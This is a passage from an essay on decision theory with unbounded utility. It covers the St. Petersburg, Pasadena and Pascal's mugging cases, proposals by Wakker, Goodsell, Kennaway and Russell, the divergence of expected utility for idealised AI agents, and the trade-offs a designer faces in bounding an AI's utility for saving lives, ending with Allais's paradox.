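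Excluding S is consistent, but it is hard to explain why no agent could ever face it. Suppose every decision a woman might face has finitely many possible outcomes, but there are infinitely many decisions she might face. When her parents decide how to raise her, they face a mixture of all those decisions. Learning presents the same difficulty. Russell and Isaacs point out that before we look out of a window, there is no finite list of exactly what we might see. If each possible sight would leave the agent with an acceptable lottery, its present situation is an infinite mixture of those lotteries. So the restriction has to cover what the agent may believe as well as what anyone may offer it.

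### Choices at different times

Some philosophers hold that rationality applies only to what an agent does at a single time. On this view, Lin was right both to set out and to keep her ticket. Her two choices are like those of two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each act rationally and still both end up worse off. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued similarly in 2004 that a rational person can suffer because she cannot control what she will do later.

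Russell and Isaacs reply that this objection equally undermines the argument from losses over time for the ordinary sure-thing principle. Anyone who uses money pumps to defend the finite axioms therefore can't dismiss Lin's loss merely because it takes two steps. But their reply doesn't work against someone who defends the finite axioms in another way. Russell and Isaacs concede that some other defences, such as those based on the long run, do not extend easily to infinite gambles.

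Lin could also commit in advance to making the swap. She would then have to hand over a ticket she values above any sum of money for $116, knowing that B is worth $16. Russell and Isaacs say that this amounts to ignoring decision theory in every decision except the decision to commit.

### Rejecting the countable principle

In *Decision theory unbound* (*Noûs*, 2024), Goodsell keeps unbounded utility and rejects the countable sure-thing principle. The resulting theory retains completeness, the ordinary sure-thing principle and the rule that only probabilities matter, and Goodsell proves that it is consistent.

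Two gambles on the same series of coin tosses show what such an agent has to accept. The first pays 2ⁿ units of utility if the first tails comes on toss n. The second works the same way but starts counting at the second toss. They have the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they should be equally good. But suppose we learn that, after the first toss, it took another n tosses to get tails. The second gamble then pays 2ⁿ. The first pays 2 if the first toss was tails and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it was heads, which averages 2ⁿ + 1. So the first gamble is better whatever n is. Goodsell has to deny that this makes it better overall.

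A third gamble gives a reason to say instead that the two gambles are not equally good. It pays 2 if the first toss is heads and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it is tails, so it has the same prizes and probabilities as the other two. Together, the first and third always pay 2 + 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 2 more than twice what the second pays. An agent that values a bundle of gambles by adding up their values therefore can't consider all three equally good. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, show that this conflict arises generally once gambles like the St. Petersburg are allowed. If the agent keeps the addition rule, it has to abandon the VNM assumption that a gamble is just a list of outcomes and probabilities.

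Russell and Isaacs are not certain that bounding utility is the right response either. They discuss Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, provided the extra life was long enough. They see nothing wrong with his preferences. But if no finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar, a gamble on his lifespan could cause him the same kind of loss as Lin's.

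## Keeping unbounded utility by limiting the gambles

The contradictions so far depend on gambles like the St. Petersburg game. An agent could keep unbounded utility and the idea behind P7 if it did not have to rank all such gambles. Christiano derives a contradiction of this kind in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, but accepts that someone could plausibly refuse to have preferences over arbitrary probability distributions. We then need a rule for which gambles the agent must rank. The rule can't refer to expected utility, because the axioms are supposed to produce the utility function.

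### Capping the prizes

Wakker bases such a rule on what happens to a gamble when we limit its prizes. To cap a gamble, we choose an outcome and put it in place of every better prize. To put a floor under a gamble, we choose an outcome and put it in place of every worse prize. Wakker calls preferences truncation-continuous if they meet two conditions:

- If a gamble is strictly better than some finite gamble, it is still strictly better after we cap it at some high enough outcome.
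- If a gamble is strictly worse than some finite gamble, it is still strictly worse after we put some low enough floor under it.

Suppose an investor values every dollar equally, however much she gains or loses. She prefers an investment whose profit follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $100, to a guaranteed $49.90. If we cap the profit at $250, the expected profit falls by 85 cents and she would rather have the $49.90. A cap of $350 lowers it by about 4 cents, so she still prefers the investment, as truncation-continuity requires. Savage's axioms exclude this investor because her utility is unbounded.

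Wakker's theorem applies to a list of acts that the agent must rank. The list has to contain every finite gamble and, for each infinite gamble it includes, some capped and floored versions of that gamble. We can otherwise choose which infinite gambles to include.

| Savage's postulates | Wakker's conditions |
|---|---|
| P1, for every act | The same, for acts on the list |
| P2, P3 and P6 | The same, for finite gambles only |
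| P4 and P5 | Unchanged |
| P7 | A similar dominance condition that covers several events at once |
| None | Every gamble on the list is exactly as good as some finite gamble |
| None | Truncation-continuity |

If the agent meets these conditions, it ranks everything on the list by expected utility, and its utility can be unbounded. The proof starts with finite gambles. It then handles gambles whose prizes all lie between two outcomes by squeezing them between finite gambles, as we did with the country walk. That leaves gambles with no best or no worst prize. Suppose a gamble has a worst prize but no best one. By dominance, it is at least as good as each of its capped versions. If it were worth more than its expected utility, some finite gamble would be worse than it but better than all its capped versions, which would violate truncation-continuity.

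The last two conditions exclude different gambles. One excludes the St. Petersburg gamble with prizes in utility, which is better than every finite gamble and so can't be exactly as good as one. The other, truncation-continuity, excludes gambles in which both the expected gains and the expected losses are infinite, because capping the gains leaves a gamble that is worse than any finite one.

Savage had not noticed that his axioms imply bounded utility, so Wakker checked that his own conditions do not. He gives an example that meets every condition, in which the outcomes are all the real numbers and each number is its own utility, so utility is unbounded. He also proves a similar theorem for lotteries, which extends the VNM axioms to infinite lotteries with finite expected utility.

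Wakker attributes the bound to completeness. He calls completeness over a large set of options the most questionable condition in decision theory, a view he shares with Robert Aumann and David Schmeidler. The theorem doesn't prove that completeness is responsible, because dropping P7 also removes the bound. The better argument for his conclusion is that limiting completeness sacrifices so little, since the investor can still rank every gamble with a finite expected utility in the ordinary way, by that expected utility.

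### Being offered an excluded gamble

Kennaway's *Utility need not be bounded* limits the gambles by a method from calculus. Mathematicians define the area under a curve for simple shapes, extend the definition to limits of those shapes, and accept that some curves have no area. Kennaway likewise starts with finite gambles and adds infinite ones as limits. He admits a gamble that yields 1, 2, 3, ... units of utility with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., which Savage's axioms exclude even though its expected utility is 2. He also admits the St. Petersburg gamble and assigns it infinite utility.

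He excludes the Pasadena gamble, whose expected utility is the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … . This adds up to about 0.69 in the order given, but rearranging the terms can make it add up to any number, and a gamble's prizes have no set order.

A commenter asked what the agent should do if a stranger claimed to be God and offered to let it play such a game for $1,000. The agent should presumably give the claim a probability above zero. It then needs a preference between paying and refusing, which the theory doesn't supply. The commenter compared limiting the gambles to avoiding Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about voting, by ignoring the elections that cause trouble.

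Kennaway replied that anyone can ask "but what if?" about any theory, and that he puts these games outside the scope of his. He added that he excludes less than Savage does. This is a fair answer to someone who believes in bounded utility only because Savage's axioms imply it. But an agent with bounded utility can evaluate the stranger's offer, because the utility of the payout is limited, however many dollars it is. Kennaway's agent will also either pay or refuse, but his theory doesn't determine which. The same problem can affect ordinary decisions, because the agent can't compare options that differ even slightly in their probability of leading to a Pasadena gamble.

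Admitting the St. Petersburg gamble with a single infinite value also causes a problem, because a ticket for the gamble is then no better than a coin toss for a ticket. Kennaway accepts that P2 therefore fails for infinite gambles.

### Equal odds, unequal value

We could try to avoid these ties by giving infinite gambles different values. But as we have seen, an agent then can't follow both the rule that the values of gambles add up and the rule that only odds and prizes matter. Three tickets from Seidenfeld and colleagues help to show where the two rules part. One coin is tossed until it lands heads, on toss n, and a second coin is tossed once. The table gives the payments in units of utility:

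| Ticket | Second coin lands heads | Second coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| X₁ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 |
| X₂ | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |

All three tickets have the same prizes at the same odds, yet X₁ and X₂ together always pay 2 more than two copies of Z.

The disagreement is over how much a Z ticket is worth when all its prizes are doubled. X₁ gives an even chance of 2 or of this doubled ticket. If Z is worth V and the doubled ticket is worth 2V, then X₁ is worth V + 1, more than Z. But X₁ has the same odds and prizes as Z, so if only those matter, X₁ is worth V and the doubled ticket must be worth 2V − 2. Seidenfeld and colleagues work in de Finetti's theory, in which the values of gambles add up, so they give up the rule that only odds and prizes matter. A VNM agent would have to keep that rule and accept that doubling every prize less than doubles the ticket's value.

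De Finetti's theory allows a similar conflict even when expected values are finite. Suppose a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and gamble X pays n, the number of tosses. X has an expected value of 2, but the theory lets an agent value it at 2 + b, where b is a bonus for the unlimited prizes. Two more gambles also depend on a second fair coin. W₁ pays n + 1 if that coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, and W₂ does the reverse. Each has the same odds and prizes as X, and together they always pay 2 more than X. If all three gambles are worth 2 + b, then 2(2 + b) = (2 + b) + 2, so b must be zero.

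Truncation-continuity also rules out the bonus, because no capped version of X is worth more than 2. The two rules therefore never conflict for gambles on Wakker's list, and they conflict again only if we allow the St. Petersburg gamble.

### Infinite and ordered values

Ord's hyperreal values can follow either rule, depending on the order of addition, so using them doesn't settle which rule is right. If we add up the contributions of the coin tosses, Z is worth the infinite number ω, the doubled ticket is worth 2ω, and X₁ is worth ω + 1, give or take an infinitesimal. If we go up the scale of prizes instead, as Ord recommends, Z and X₁ have the same value, L, and the doubled ticket is worth 2L − 2.

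Hyperreals can also leave some sums without a definite value. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals either −ω/2 or ω/2 + 1/2, depending on a technical choice in the construction of the hyperreals. Nobody can fully specify that choice, because it involves infinitely many decisions and no rule settles them all. Ord treats such sums as indeterminate, so an agent that follows him must either leave some comparisons open or settle them arbitrarily.

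Unlike Wakker, Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, requires the agent to rank every gamble. He keeps independence but drops continuity for infinite gambles. In its place he assumes stochastic dominance, the principle that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones improves a gamble. He also adds two symmetry principles. Under the first, shifting all the utilities in two gambles by the same amount, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, shouldn't change which gamble is better. Under the second, reversing the sign of every utility should reverse the comparison.

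These principles determine the value of some gambles that Kennaway leaves out. Let A pay −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The terms of its expected utility are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, so the sum never converges. But A is the same as an even chance of −2 or of a gamble that multiplies every prize in A by −2. Suppose A is better than a certain −1/2. By the symmetry principles, multiplying by −2 reverses the comparison, so the multiplied gamble is worse than a certain 1. By independence, A is then worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2, and this contradicts the supposition. Supposing that A is worse than −1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so A must be exactly as good as −1/2. Goodsell also shows that the Pasadena gamble is worth ln 2, or about 0.69.

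Goodsell proves that the principles are consistent, so an agent can have unbounded utility and still rank everything. Without a further continuity condition, the basic theory does not quite imply expected utility, even for gambles with finite expected utility. His agent also ranks lotteries, so it must accept that doubling every St. Petersburg prize doesn't double the value. This seems a less serious problem than having no answer to an offer. However, the symmetry principles are hard to test against intuition, because nobody has clear intuitions about gambles like A.

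Russell also drops continuity but keeps countable independence. He argues that there are strong reasons to think rationality requires countable independence, while continuity may be only a technical convenience. His agent uses the ordered sequences of numbers described earlier. The numbers in each position are bounded, so the agent still can't have the investor's preferences. Russell's theory ranks every lottery in its scope because it excludes the preferences that make St. Petersburg gambles possible.

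### When every option is an infinite gamble

Wakker's approach helps only if the agent's actual options are on the list. The idealised AI that gives every computable world some probability may have no options on it. de Blanc's proof shows why. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs, in some fixed order, prints before stopping. For any computable function f, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many n. For each n, we can write a program for a world that repeats everything the AI has seen so far, runs the program that prints B(n), and then gives the AI perceptions with a utility of at least B(n).

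A fixed recipe produces each of these worlds, so a computer can calculate a lower limit on each one's probability. B(n) exceeds 1 divided by that limit for infinitely many n, and each such world adds at least 1 to the AI's expected utility, so the total is infinite or undefined. More experience doesn't help, because we can always build the worlds to match what the AI has observed. Although these worlds treat all policies alike, slightly longer programs can reserve the enormous utility for an AI that takes one particular action, so we can't ignore the problem.

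An uncomputable utility function can avoid this result, but only if it grows slowly enough. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* proves that expected utility diverges for any function whose absolute value always exceeds that of some unbounded computable function. De Blanc's example of a function that avoids divergence is the complexity of what the AI perceives, measured by the length of the shortest program that generates it. It is unbounded and has a finite expected value, but it doesn't resemble anything people want an AI to pursue.

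The AI's expected utilities can also be finite if it considers fewer worlds, for example by ignoring all programs above a certain length. But the largest utilities can come from the longest programs it still considers, so its choices may depend on where the designer put the cutoff. The standard version of AIXI avoids the problem by bounding utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI as maximising a sum of rewards, weighted by discounts that have a finite total. Because each reward is limited, the sum is too.

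De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption might be that utility depends only on what the AI perceives, which is like caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family. The draft note *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* sketches a version of the argument without this assumption, in which the AI cares about the number of happy lives in the universe. For each m, one possible world matches all the AI's observations and then contains m↑↑↑m happy lives. When m is 3, that number is a tower of powers of 3 more than seven trillion levels high. Doubling m makes the world's program about one bit longer and so halves the world's probability, but the number of lives grows by vastly more. Expected utility therefore diverges again.

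### Penalising large stakes

A common reply is that worlds with huge numbers of lives at stake deserve much lower probabilities. If one person decides the fate of N people, only about one person in N can be in that position, so the AI should apply a "leverage penalty" by dividing its probability of being in it by N. This cancels the factor of N from the lives at stake, so each world contributes roughly its original probability to the expected utility. Those original probabilities add up to at most 1, so the expected utility is finite.

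*The trouble with unbounded utility functions* raises a difficulty about beings that matter morally but never make decisions. Suppose a world contains one decision-maker and N animals that can suffer. If the AI reasons as though it were a random decision-maker, it is no coincidence that it has all the influence, so there is no reason for a penalty. Denying that the animals matter would restore the penalty, but it would be strange to adopt a moral view because it makes a sum converge.

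The penalty also makes the AI very hard to convince. If 10³⁰ lives depend on its decision, it needs about a hundred independent clues, each doubling the odds, just to cancel the penalty. An AI in that position could keep acting as if it were not, despite evidence that would convince anybody else.

de Blanc's theorem implies a further restriction when utility is computable, unbounded and based on perceptions. If expected utility is to converge and every computable world keeps some probability, no program can take the description of any such world and reliably calculate a positive lower limit on its probability. So we can't get suitable probabilities by adding some other simple, computable penalty to the one for program length.

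Even where the penalty works, it may not preserve unbounded utility in any way that affects the AI's choices. Dividing a world's probability by N has the same effect on every comparison as dividing all the utilities in that world by N instead. If utility is proportional to the number of lives at stake, the divided utilities are bounded. The AI therefore makes the same choices as one that has no penalty but gives each life less weight in worlds where more lives are at stake.

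## What bounded utility costs human values

Every way of keeping unbounded utility gives something up, so we also need to know the price of accepting the bound that P1 to P7 imply. Suppose a donor values saving lives without limit. She thinks that saving twice as many people is twice as good, whatever the numbers, and she ranks gambles by the expected number of lives saved. She wants an AI to act for her. Its designer wants it to satisfy all seven of Savage's axioms, and gives it the utility function

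u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/N),

where n is the number of lives saved and N is 10 billion. Utility rises with every life but never reaches 1.

The donor would rather take an even chance of saving 100 billion people than save 10 billion for certain, because the expected number saved is five times as high. The AI would rather save the 10 billion for certain, which has a utility of 0.632, than take the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.500. Increasing the number of people the gamble could save wouldn't change the AI's choice, because it prefers the certain 10 billion to any gamble with less than a 63.2% chance of success. Once 100 billion people are safe, saving the next 10 billion adds about 1/22,000 as much utility as saving the first 10 billion did.

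At smaller stakes the two hardly differ. The donor is indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and a 50% chance of saving twice as many. The AI wants better odds, but not by much until billions of lives are at stake:

| People saved for certain | Equally good chance of saving twice as many |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 50.0025% |
| 1 billion | 52.5% |
| 10 billion | 73.1% |
| 100 billion | 99.995% |

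### What the AI keeps

The AI agrees with the donor whenever the outcomes are certain, because it always prefers to save more people. A function like u can map any unbounded utility function into a fixed range without changing the order of the outcomes, so only the attitude to risk changes. Since utility does not measure welfare, the AI can also agree that the last person it saves matters as much as the first.

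The designer has to apply the bound in the right place, though. Suppose the donor thinks saving a species is as good as saving 1,000 people. If the designer converts species into lives and applies u to the total, the AI will always use that exchange rate. If he gives lives and species separate bounded functions and adds the results, the rate will change as the AI saves more of either. After saving 100 billion people, the AI would let 22 million others die to save its first species.

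### "Not up for grabs"

The philosopher Vann McGee argued that an agent with unbounded utility is open to a Dutch book made up of infinitely many bets. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to bounding utility, answering that "the utility function is not up for grabs". He loves life without any upper limit, and he doesn't think an argument about bets is a reason to want less of it.

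The donor's preferences between finite gambles obey the VNM axioms and determine an unbounded utility function. She breaks the axioms only over infinite gambles. A common reply is that someone who breaks the axioms has no utility function to protect, because a utility function only summarises preferences that obey them, but this doesn't apply to her finite choices. To fix the infinite case, the designer has overruled her on the choice between 10 billion lives and an even chance of 100 billion, where she was consistent. Yudkowsky is right to resist this unless there is a good argument for it.

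Bounded utility requires total utilitarians to give up more. They hold that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, and usually also that a gamble is better the higher its expected total. The AI keeps the first belief and drops the second. The forum post *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* accepts that an agent can rationally do this, but doubts that the agent would still have much reason to be a utilitarian. Formal arguments for utilitarianism rely on principles that a bounded function of total well-being violates, such as the principle that a choice shouldn't depend on people it can't affect.

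### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. She accepts, and he offers her 100 years with a probability of 0.999², or about 0.998. Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them her ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

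A timid agent refuses one of the trades, however large the devil makes the prize, while a reckless agent accepts them all. The only other possibility is to prefer each ticket to the one before it but not the last to the first, which violates transitivity. Both the VNM axioms and Savage's require transitivity, so an agent that obeys either set must be timid or reckless. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility has an upper limit and reckless otherwise.

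If we apply u to years instead of lives, the AI makes eleven trades. It then has a 98.9% chance of living 100 billion years, and it refuses a 98.8% chance of a trillion years or of any longer life. Many people would accept any one of the devil's trades but would never want the final ticket, so their preferences are inconsistent before we choose a utility function. An AI with a bounded function would avoid the final ticket, as they want, but would refuse some trades they would accept. An AI with an unbounded function would accept those trades and end up with the final ticket.

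Beckstead and Thomas give another example in which refusing looks worse. A machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An upgrade would make it save 10,000 instead, but one time in a hundred the upgraded machine would malfunction and save only 999. Each further upgrade multiplies the number saved by ten if the machine works properly and reduces it by one if the machine malfunctions. After a thousand upgrades, it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people if it works properly and nobody if it malfunctions. Our AI refuses the tenth upgrade, which would raise the number saved from a trillion to ten trillion, because it gives more weight to the one extra person who would die in a malfunction, which has a probability of 0.1%.

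### Wilkinson's defence of recklessness

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should be reckless. In his main example, you can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One will provide bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria. The other will study how to build computers from positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. This research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice, however tiny the chance.

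Wilkinson gives little weight to the intuition that this is absurd, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. This is a fair point, but people are no better at imagining a trillion lives, and the case for accepting all the devil's trades depends on intuitions about far larger numbers. He admits that refusing a trade may seem a minor drawback if it avoids recklessness.

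He puts more weight on an argument about scale. If one gamble is better than another, he thinks it should stay better when we multiply the value of every outcome by the same number. The AI violates this principle. It prefers a 60% chance of saving 2 billion people to saving 1 billion for certain, but it prefers saving 10 billion for certain to a 60% chance of saving 20 billion. A reversal like this can make sense for money, because an extra dollar does less for someone who already has many. But the donor thinks each life adds the same value no matter how many others there are.

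A defender of the AI can answer that u describes how much risk to take with lives, not how much they are worth. But the belief that all lives count equally doesn't imply that caution should set in at 10 billion, or at any other number, so the designer needs another basis for choosing N.

The AI's caution also leads to worse results in the long run. Suppose that, a hundred times, it can either save 10 billion people or toss a coin to save 100 billion or nobody. The tosses would almost certainly save about five times as many people in total, and the probability that they would fail to save more is below one in 10¹⁶. Even if we offer it all hundred tosses as a package, the AI prefers to save a trillion people for certain, because the one-in-10³⁰ chance of losing every toss outweighs everything else. The philosopher Bradley Monton doubts that the long run should guide people who live only once.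 Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so the gains and losses can still average out. This reply seems right about coin tosses, but it gives much weaker support to the positronium research unless people make a great many similar bets.

### Lives elsewhere and lives lost

The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit objected to moral theories on which the happiness of the ancient Egyptians affects whether it is good to have a child today. Bounded utility invites the same objection if n counts all the happy lives there have ever been, not just those the AI saves, because distant events could then determine how much another life adds.

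The AI passes the simplest version of this test. If k other people exist whatever the AI does, their existence multiplies every difference in utility by e^(−k/N), which leaves its preferences between gambles unchanged. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) uses a function of the same kind to show that this is possible. The preferences also stay the same if k is uncertain but independent of how the gambles turn out, though they can change if k is linked to the outcomes.

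Suppose historians are almost certain that 300 billion people lived happily in the past, but there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the records are fake and none of them did. An AI with bounded utility can save 10 billion people if the records are genuine, or 1 million if they are fake. It chooses the 1 million, because if the records are genuine, utility is already so close to its limit that 10 billion more lives add almost nothing. The AI therefore bets on a long shot, which bounding utility was supposed to prevent. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case.

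Losses cause a worse problem. If we treat lives lost as negative values of n, utility falls ever faster, with no lower limit. The AI would then consider a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing 300 billion people worse than losing 24 billion for certain, although the expected loss from the risk is less than one life. P7 requires utility to have a lower limit as well as an upper one, so it rules this function out.

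The designer could instead give the loss of m lives a utility of −(1 − e^(−m/N)), so that utility stays between −1 and 1. The AI then prefers an even chance of losing 100 billion people to losing 10 billion for certain. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of risk-seeking especially hard to accept, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. The AI's choices also come to depend on distant events. If it learns that a disaster in another galaxy has killed 100 billion people, it will give up saving 10 billion here for an even chance of saving 100 billion.

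Russell proves that a different formula would not solve this. Given the sure-thing principle and a few other assumptions, an agent whose choices never depend on a known number of distant lives must be reckless about gains or about losses. One of the assumptions is that enough good in one place can make up for a loss in another. The designer could reject it by giving each galaxy its own bounded function and adding the results. The AI could then ignore other galaxies, but it would care where people live. A hundred billion people would have a utility of 1.00 in one galaxy and 1.99 if spread evenly over two.

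### Pascal's mugging and the size of N

Bounded utility does protect the donor from Pascal's mugging, a case that Yudkowsky devised. A stranger threatens to use magical powers to kill a vast number of people unless she gives him $5, and she can't be certain that he is lying. If her utility were unbounded, he could always name a number large enough to make her pay, unless her doubts grew as fast as the number. He could also promise to save people instead.

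If the AI's utility is bounded above and below, the mugger can't make his promise arbitrarily valuable by naming more lives. If the AI thinks there is a probability ε that he will keep his promise, the promise is worth less than saving about εN people for certain, however many lives he names. With N at 10 billion and odds of one in a trillion, that limit is a hundredth of a life, or $20 if $2,000 saves a life, as in Wilkinson's example. The AI would therefore still pay the $5 if he named a large enough number, and would refuse every number only if the odds were below about one in 4 trillion. Bounded utility stops the mugger from raising his price without limit, but whether it stops the AI from paying at all depends on how low the bound is.

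Raising N brings the AI closer to the donor in ordinary gambles and makes it easier to mug:

| N | Chance of saving 100 billion that is as good as a certain 10 billion | Most lives it would give up for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 63.2% | 0.01 |
| 1 trillion | 10.5% | 1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10.0% | 1,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 10.0% | 100 million |

The donor would answer 10% and no limit. Setting N at 1 trillion as a compromise would only move the original disagreement to larger numbers of people, because the AI would still prefer saving a trillion people for certain to an even chance of saving ten trillion.

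We could try to measure N by asking people for the smallest chance of saving an unlimited number of lives that they would accept instead of saving 10 billion for sure. An answer of 1% would put N at about a trillion. But the donor would accept any chance, however small, and few other people have a settled answer. The axioms don't settle N either, because they permit any finite bound.

The designer can't settle the matter by mixing the two functions either. Suppose he gives a weight of 99% to u and 1% to the donor's function, n/N. The mixture is unbounded, so the AI becomes reckless and prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁴ people to saving 10 billion for certain. Beckstead and Thomas raise this as a general problem for anyone who is unsure which theory of value is true and responds by maximising expected utility across the theories. If even one of the theories is reckless, the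 resulting preferences are reckless too. The designer can avoid this by bounding the donor's function before adding it to the mixture, but that already decides the matter in favour of bounded utility.

### What unbounded value costs the donor

The donor's preferences have strange consequences once infinitely many lives are possible. She prefers a tiny chance of saving a large enough finite number of lives to any certain result, so she must also prefer the same chance of saving infinitely many. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants could either build an excellent finite utopia or search for a way to produce infinite value that they are almost sure doesn't exist. If they shared the donor's values, they would keep searching until they were completely certain they would fail. The AI can assign a utility of 1 to saving infinitely many lives and build the utopia instead.

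She also has trouble combining impartiality with stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. In an example from Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, a ticket that wins a scooter on any red card is better than one that wins it on any club, even though the second ticket sometimes wins when the first loses. Russell shows that the usual statement of the principle fails for some incomparable or infinite values, but this problem doesn't arise for numbers of lives.

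Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, sets stochastic dominance against the idea that only each possible person's prospects matter. God tosses a coin until it lands tails, on toss n, and then presses a red or a blue button at random. Somebody on Saturn has already set the blue button to create 2ⁿ happy people there. You must set one of the buttons to create 2ⁿ happy people on Jupiter:

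| Your choice | God presses red | God presses blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2ⁿ people on Jupiter | 2ⁿ people on Saturn |
| Blue | Nobody | 2ⁿ people on each planet |

Every possible person has the same chance of existing whether the donor chooses red or blue. But red creates 2, 4, 8, ... people with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Blue gives the same probabilities of 4, 8 and every larger number, but has a 1/2 chance of creating nobody instead of two people. If more happy people are better, stochastic dominance favours red. The donor therefore needs to know what the Saturnians did, although neither choice affects them.

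Russell reaches a similar result about distant galaxies. Let lottery W create 2ⁿ happy people if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but every prize is one person smaller, so W is better than either. If each galaxy's contribution is independent of the other's, running W in two galaxies should be better than running X in one and Y in the other. But a second coin can link X and Y, as it linked the tickets from Seidenfeld and colleagues. One lottery then creates a single person and the other creates 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, so together they always create 2ⁿ⁺¹ people, as many as two copies of W. If only the number of happy people matters, the donor must give up stochastic dominance or let distant galaxies affect her choices.

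These theorems weaken the complaint that bounded utility makes distant lives matter, because unbounded utility does so too. But the donor runs into the problem only with infinite gambles like the St. Petersburg, while the AI can run into it in gambles with only two or three possible outcomes. Russell notes that a principle restricted to finite gambles would still favour the donor's side, but he finds it hard to see why distant lives should be irrelevant to finite gambles but relevant to infinite ones.

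Wilkinson's last argument for recklessness relies on our uncertainty about the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose the risky option is no better than the safe one whatever happened there. Uncertainty about the past can still make the risky option better by stochastic dominance. Someone who rejects recklessness may therefore prefer the risky option while knowing that more research would change her mind, whatever it found. Russell replies that if such foreseeable changes of mind are irrational, then recklessness is irrational too, because it leads to the same kind of change when someone compares two St. Petersburg gambles. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends his premises against objections from Russell and Goodsell.

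In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes to avoid choosing between timidity and recklessness by keeping stochastic dominance but dropping the requirement to maximise expected value. If we are uncertain enough about how much value the world already contains, stochastic dominance alone supports most of the sensible choices that maximising expected value does. But as Russell points out, it ranks a reckless gamble neither above nor below a safe option. An agent that neither prefers one of these options nor is indifferent between them violates completeness, so an AI that must satisfy either the VNM axioms or Savage's cannot use this solution.

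## What the shared axioms cost human preferences

The VNM axioms and Savage's postulates both require completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. In Savage's system, P1 contains the first two, P2 corresponds to independence, and P6 corresponds to continuity. Dropping P7 relaxes none of these requirements, and they apply to small everyday gambles as much as to gambles over billions of lives. Transitivity requires little sacrifice, because hardly anyone wants to keep circular preferences. The other three rule out preferences that many people hold and that some still defend after careful thought.

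### Allais's choices

In Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais gave Savage some imaginary choices between lotteries, and Savage's answers violated his own axioms. Allais published the best-known version the following year. Savage later laid out choices of this kind as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. With Allais's prizes, in millions of francs, the options are:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
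|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because A is certain to make them rich. They also choose D over C, because a 10% chance of winning feels about the same as an 11% chance and D's prize is five times as large.

A and B give the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so under P2 those tickets can't affect either choice. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. As Pawitan and Lee note, P2 amounts to VNM independence when the odds are known, so the VNM axioms rule out the usual choices too.

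It doesn't help to suppose that people are very averse to risk. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, 100 million francs and 500 million francs. Preferring A to B means that

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀, and so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

No three numbers satisfy both conditions. If we set u₀ to 0 and u₁ to 1, an agent that maximises expected utility chooses A and C when u₅ is below 1.1, and B and D when it is above. An AI that follows the axioms while acting for someone who wants A and D has to overrule one of those choices, and the axioms don't determine which.

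When Savage saw the tickets laid out, he kept A, switched from D to C, and wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais saw no error in choosing A and D, which meets his only three conditions for rationality: ranking the options consistently, using the known odds, and preferring a lottery that offers a better chance of good prizes. He thought a very prudent person could reasonably value certainty highly when it was available and stop doing so when both options were risky. The usual argument for independence is that only one ticket will come up, so the others are irrelevant. Allais answered that someone choosing before the draw may care about the whole spread of chances.

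We could try to reconcile the choices by treating "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". The two inequalities would then contain different values of u₀ and no longer conflict. But if a designer may split outcomes whenever somebody's choices violate independence, the axiom doesn't rule out any choices.

### How many people choose this way

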